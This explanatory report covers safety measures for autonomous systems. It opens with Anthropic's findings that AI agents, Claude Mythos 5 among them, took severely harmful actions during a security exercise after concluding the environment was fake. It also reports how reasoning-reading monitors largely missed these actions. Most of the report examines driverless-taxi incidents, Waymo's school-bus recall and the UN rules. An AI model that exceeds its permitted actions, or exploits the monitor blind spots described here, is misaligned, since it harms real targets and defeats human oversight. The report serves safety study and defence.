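Training may encourage this error. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" whenever it is unsure will usually be right until it is deployed. Anthropic considers such a bias possible but found no definite cause, and milder forms of the reasoning did not become more common during training. Training on more tasks that reward an agent for stopping at a legitimate obstacle seemed to help, lowering the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

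Developers cannot easily test whether a model will mistake a real environment for a simulation, because a model that suspects a simulation during a test is correct. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, so it is uncertain how they would behave if they believed it was real.

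Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have caught three of the incidents. Auto mode's check would have blocked 66% and 55% of the actions in two of them but only 7% in the other, possibly because its instructions allowed the normal activities of a security exercise. Another monitor, which read the model's reasoning, flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But in a different incident, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model had not acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. A developer may therefore want two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that does not.

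### Isolating test environments

An agent may be wrong about whether it is in a test, so the test environment has to be safe either way. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners who run such tests to block internet access by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Before the test, they should have the model try to break out under close supervision, so that people can find weaknesses in the isolation. During the test, a live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds and alert a person. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it cannot.

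Anthropic recommends telling the agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, the agent has a reason to doubt what it sees. An experiment from the September assessment supports this advice. Researchers replayed moments from one incident with extra evidence that the target was real, and the model still acted against it in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% without that evidence. When they added a clear statement that access was prohibited, the model stopped entirely. The experiment covered only one model in one situation, but the change only requires rewording an instruction.

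The same precautions apply to less dangerous agents. A test copy of the shop's order database should not contain the password for the live payment system, or a practice refund could pay out real money.

### What each safeguard assumes, costs and misses

| Safeguard | What it assumes | What it costs | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure detector | The runs that set the threshold resemble deployment | False alarms at roughly the chosen rate | Failures that look normal, and alarms that come too late |
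| Simplex fallback | The fallback can still succeed at the moment of the switch | Interrupted work, especially if the proven safe region is small | Conditions in which the fallback fails too |
| Shield | Its model of motion, grip and hazards is right to within a margin | Slower work, larger gaps and some unfinished tasks | Larger model errors, and hazards it does not track |
| Permissions, caps and isolation | Systems outside the agent enforce them correctly | Delays for anything beyond the limits | Any harm within the limits |
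| Automated action check | The check can tell what the user authorised | Retries after false blocks | Dangerous actions that seem to have the user's consent |

Combining safeguards helps most when they rely on different assumptions. A barrier function and a braking fallback that both assume a friction of 0.8 would fail together on an icy road. A speed limit adds more protection because it shortens the stopping distance whatever the friction is. At 36 km/h instead of 72, the car in the example would need 12.5 metres to stop on the slippery road instead of 50. Like a spending cap on a help desk, a speed limit reduces the harm a mistake can do. Driverless-taxi companies also restrict where and in what weather their cars may drive.

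## How have these measures worked in driverless taxis?

Driverless taxi companies have used nearly all of these measures, including simulation, human supervisors, staged release and limits on where the cars may go. The cars' failures are unusually well documented because US companies must report certain crashes to the government and federal investigators publish their findings. In the most important early case, someone died even though a person was behind the wheel to prevent crashes.

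### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different moments, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the label changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

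The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing sudden stops. At 43 mph, a car that can slow by 8 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop, roughly the distance that was left. Braking at once might not have prevented the collision, but it would have greatly reduced the car's speed at impact.

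The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also faulted Uber's supervision of its drivers. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. Cabin cameras could have revealed inattentive drivers, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings.

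Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 and collided at under 10 mph in the other three.

The driver's lapse was foreseeable because people become less vigilant when a machine rarely fails. Uber's design did little to compensate for it. The one-second delay and the disabled brakes were tolerable only if the driver was paying attention, so one person's distraction caused several safeguards to fail at once.

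Uber told the investigators that, in simulation, its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. A fix must pass this test, but the engineers already knew what the pedestrian would do, so the result is weak evidence that the software would respond well to another pedestrian who behaves unusually.

### How Waymo decides to remove the driver

When Waymo enters a new city, it first runs its cars with trained staff behind the wheel. Its own employees then ride in cars with nobody at the wheel, and the public can use the service later. Simulation supports the decision to begin each stage.

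Engineers can use simulation to test the software in situations too dangerous to stage. In a 2022 study, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In 16 cases, they put the simulated Waymo car in the position of the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake. The car prevented 12 of these crashes, while a simulated human driver who was sober and always watching the road prevented 10. The difference is small, but the simulated human is a demanding standard, since many real drivers are tired or looking at a phone.

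Engineers can also simulate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. In 2020, Schwall and colleagues published Waymo's record for about 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, nearly all of it supervised. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and simulations showed that 29 more would probably have occurred if the drivers had not intervened. Including the simulated contacts raises the rate from about 3 to 7.7 per million miles. As with any replayed intervention, the simulated count depends on how realistically Waymo modelled other road users' reactions.

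*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, published in 2025 by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, sets out criteria for approving a new software release. They include the predicted collision rate, performance in simulated emergencies, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity and problems already found on the road. A release can fail on another criterion even if its predicted collision rate is excellent. Waymo has explained the kinds of evidence it uses more fully than the thresholds a release must meet, so outsiders can check its method more easily than its approval decisions.

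### The crash record

Waymo's software had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Over 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to September 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 80% fewer involving any injury, than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. It also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

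A modest error in the estimate for human drivers could not explain differences this large. The estimate would have to be five times too high to account for an 80% reduction. This is strong evidence that the cars have been safer than the average driver where they operate.

The comparison is weaker evidence about deaths. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched human drivers. Their calculation applies the rule of three to road deaths. The comparison also comes from Waymo's own staff, combines many versions of the software, and covers only the places and weather in which Waymo chose to drive.

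Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a much less favourable analysis from Hunter College. According to the analysis, Waymo's nationwide rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and its rate in the San Francisco Bay Area was more than three times that of the New York drivers.

Professional drivers are arguably a fairer standard for a taxi than the average motorist. But this analysis compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York, where slow, dense traffic probably makes severe crashes less common. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the roads rather than the drivers. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers on the same streets would be a better test than either analysis.

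Judging a single crash is harder still. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before impact, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Unlike the car's measured speed, the 14 mph figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how soon the human driver would have noticed the child and whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly outside a school.

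### What remote assistants do

A driverless Waymo car can ask a person working remotely for help. This assistant sees live video from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional view of its surroundings, and answers a question or suggests a path. According to Waymo, the software stays in control and can reject the suggestion. Assistants also have duties after a crash. After a crash in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

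A Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants, according to School Bus Fleet. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of them worked in the Philippines. Waymo said the typical one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car moves 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, and the assistant then needs far longer to understand the scene. Assistants therefore cannot react in time to prevent an imminent crash, though they can help a car that has stopped.

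One person can serve 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant. So many did this at once that replies came late, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Walford puts the number of stalled cars at nearly 1,600. If that many requested help at once and 70 assistants took 30 seconds to answer each request, the last car would wait more than 11 minutes.

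Testing one car at a time in a simulator would not reveal this problem, because each car's request is reasonable on its own. Developers would have to simulate the whole fleet and its human staff during an event that affects every car.

Tesla also lets remote staff steer the car. Walford describes a report to NHTSA about a Model Y that had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. The remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla had reported two earlier incidents involving remote intervention, in July 2025 and January 2026, but this was the first in which it listed the driver as remote.

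Steering a car remotely demands more of the operator than answering a question, because a delayed picture or a poor view of the ground can lead directly to a collision. The low speed limited the harm in Houston. The three incidents can't be turned into a failure rate unless Tesla also discloses how often its operators drive the cars. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, wants companies to report the miles driven and whether remote help played a part in each crash.

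### School buses: a fault that came with an update

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already used a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly predict that it was in the bus's way and pull off to clear the road. The feature had not caused this before. Engineers could have found the fault in advance only by testing the feature and the update together, with a stopped school bus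 in the scene.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In Atlanta, another car stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

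By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email that day, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would do so and whether it had fixed the software (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, gives 19 as the number of violations after the fix, but the email shows that the district had already counted 19 within a week of the fix's completion.

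The fix soon appeared incomplete. The district reported five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that cannot explain the 20th citation, on 1 December, reported in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo again refused to suspend driving at school hours because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

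On 10 December, Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the fix, so the recall did not change how they drove. Waymo said it believed the cars now did better around school buses than human drivers did.

### The remote assistant's answer

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Novi the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

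The car had stopped correctly and would probably have stayed stopped if the assistant had answered "Yes". A simulation of the driving software alone cannot reveal this kind of failure. Engineers would have to include wrong and late answers in their tests and find out how often real assistants give them. If the car's cameras detect flashing lights and an extended stop arm, the software could also ask a second person before acting on an answer that contradicts those signals, though this would add a short wait.

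Doing better than human drivers is a poor standard for stopping at school buses, because a driver has to stay stopped whatever other drivers do, and a large fleet can repeat the same mistake in every city it serves. Waymo's claim to meet that standard may well be true, since five human drivers also passed the bus that morning.

### Did the fix work?

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo responds that it has had no school-bus citations since March.

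Both facts are compatible with a fix that reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and another 18 weeks passed before the March incident. If the fix had halved the weekly number of violations, about as many would have occurred in the second period as in the first. Holidays and changes in fleet size also complicate the comparison. To measure the effect, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how many they failed to wait for.

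The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer. A citation also requires a record of the violation, which Austin gets from cameras on its buses that film vehicles passing the stop arm. According to Education Week (2026), the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations around its buses. That could mean that Waymo's cars drove better there or that fewer people were checking.

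Waymo's recall report cites "successful validation" as the reason for releasing the fix but gives no method or number of tests. The obvious method would be to run the new software on replays of recorded encounters. If it passed 20 of 20 independent encounters, the upper bound on its failure rate in similar encounters would still be about 14%. The replays would also need new variations, such as a bus partly hidden by a lorry, because engineers may otherwise fix only the cases they have seen.

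Suspending service near schools for a few hours a day would have protected children whether or not the fix worked. However, no collision had occurred, and some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass buses. These are reasonable objections to a permanent ban, but much weaker ones to a pause of a few weeks, long enough to compare the simulated result with real encounters under supervision.

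The NTSB's final report should help separate software faults from human errors. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in early 2026.

### Construction zones

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

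A fix for this problem is harder to test in simulation than one for school buses. A stop arm looks much the same everywhere, but a crew may close a ramp with cones, barrels, a sign or a parked truck, and wind or traffic may then move some of them. Replaying the reported incidents would show whether the cars now recognise those closures, but would provide little evidence about closures laid out differently.

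The company could check this by withholding some of the reported sites from the engineers until the fix is finished, then testing the fix on those sites. Good results would suggest that the software had learned something general about closures. The company could also route cars away from ramps with planned roadworks until real-world trials supported the fix, although this would not help with closures missing from the official records.

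### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two sets of rules because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement, most of which have an authority approve vehicles before sale. A global technical regulation is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States. Each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin bringing the rules into its own law, but may decline if it explains why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

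Both sets require a driverless system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers have four main duties, which the last column applies to the school-bus fault as an illustration:

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | School-bus example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Run audited procedures for controlling risk throughout the system's life | Decide what evidence a rushed fix needs before release |
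| Credible testing | Show how far its simulations, track tests and road tests can be trusted | Compare simulated bus encounters with recorded ones |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system is safe enough | Show that the car waits, even if a remote assistant gives a wrong answer |
| Monitoring in service | Record safety data, follow performance and report serious events | Count violations per stopped bus after the fix |

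*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each. For school buses, the smaller claims might be that the car recognises the bus, stops in time and waits until the signals are off. Dividing the claim this way makes gaps easier to find. For example, a reviewer who saw no claim about remote assistants could ask what happens when an assistant is wrong.

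In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Foretellix, which sells testing software, gives January 2027 for Regulation No. 185 in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The later date is more plausible for that regulation because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object.

### How a manufacturer shows that its simulator is credible

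According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, which describes the draft, the manufacturer must first state what each simulator is for and where it stops being reliable. The manufacturer must also document its assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. London works for a company that sells driving simulators.

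Suppose the simulated car stops up to 1.5 metres sooner than the real one in paired braking tests on a dry track. The manufacturer should not count a simulated stop with 1 metre to spare as a pass. It would also need separate tests before using the simulator for wet roads, because the 1.5-metre figure applies only to the conditions tested.

Assessors can run their own tests to check the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a proposed explanation would allow these tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. It would also allow virtual tests if the simulator is suited to them. Virtual tests are useful for dangerous situations, but an assessor who relied on the manufacturer's simulator would inherit its errors, so at least some of the assessor's tests need a real car.

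The rules set no minimum level of accuracy, but they require the quality of a simulation to match the risk of the decision it supports. London suggests that the drafters avoided a fixed threshold because accuracy depends heavily on how engineers configure a simulator, which makes different products hard to compare.

### Should there be fixed pass marks?

The rest of the rules take the same approach. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments*.

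Consumer Reports objects that comparing a car with an imaginary careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria. Two assessors could disagree about whether the same evidence shows that the car met the standard. The group is particularly concerned about the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly acts after the vehicles are on the road. It warns that without independent review, a company could end up using a safety case to approve itself.

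The drafters had good reasons not to rely on a fixed list of tests. Developers could tune their software to pass the tests, much as a policy learns to exploit a simulator, and no list would cover every road. A system could also pass every test and later pick up a fault from an update, as Waymo's did. Monitoring can catch such a fault if companies report it and someone else can check the reports.

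But some behaviours have a clear right answer, such as staying stopped for a school bus. Regulators could add pass marks for these while keeping the safety case. They might require 300 varied encounters with a real bus on a test track and no violations, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate in such encounters at about 1%. Developers could not train for the variations if assessors chose them and kept them secret until the test. Regulators could also require the test again whenever an update changed how the car predicts the movements of other road users.
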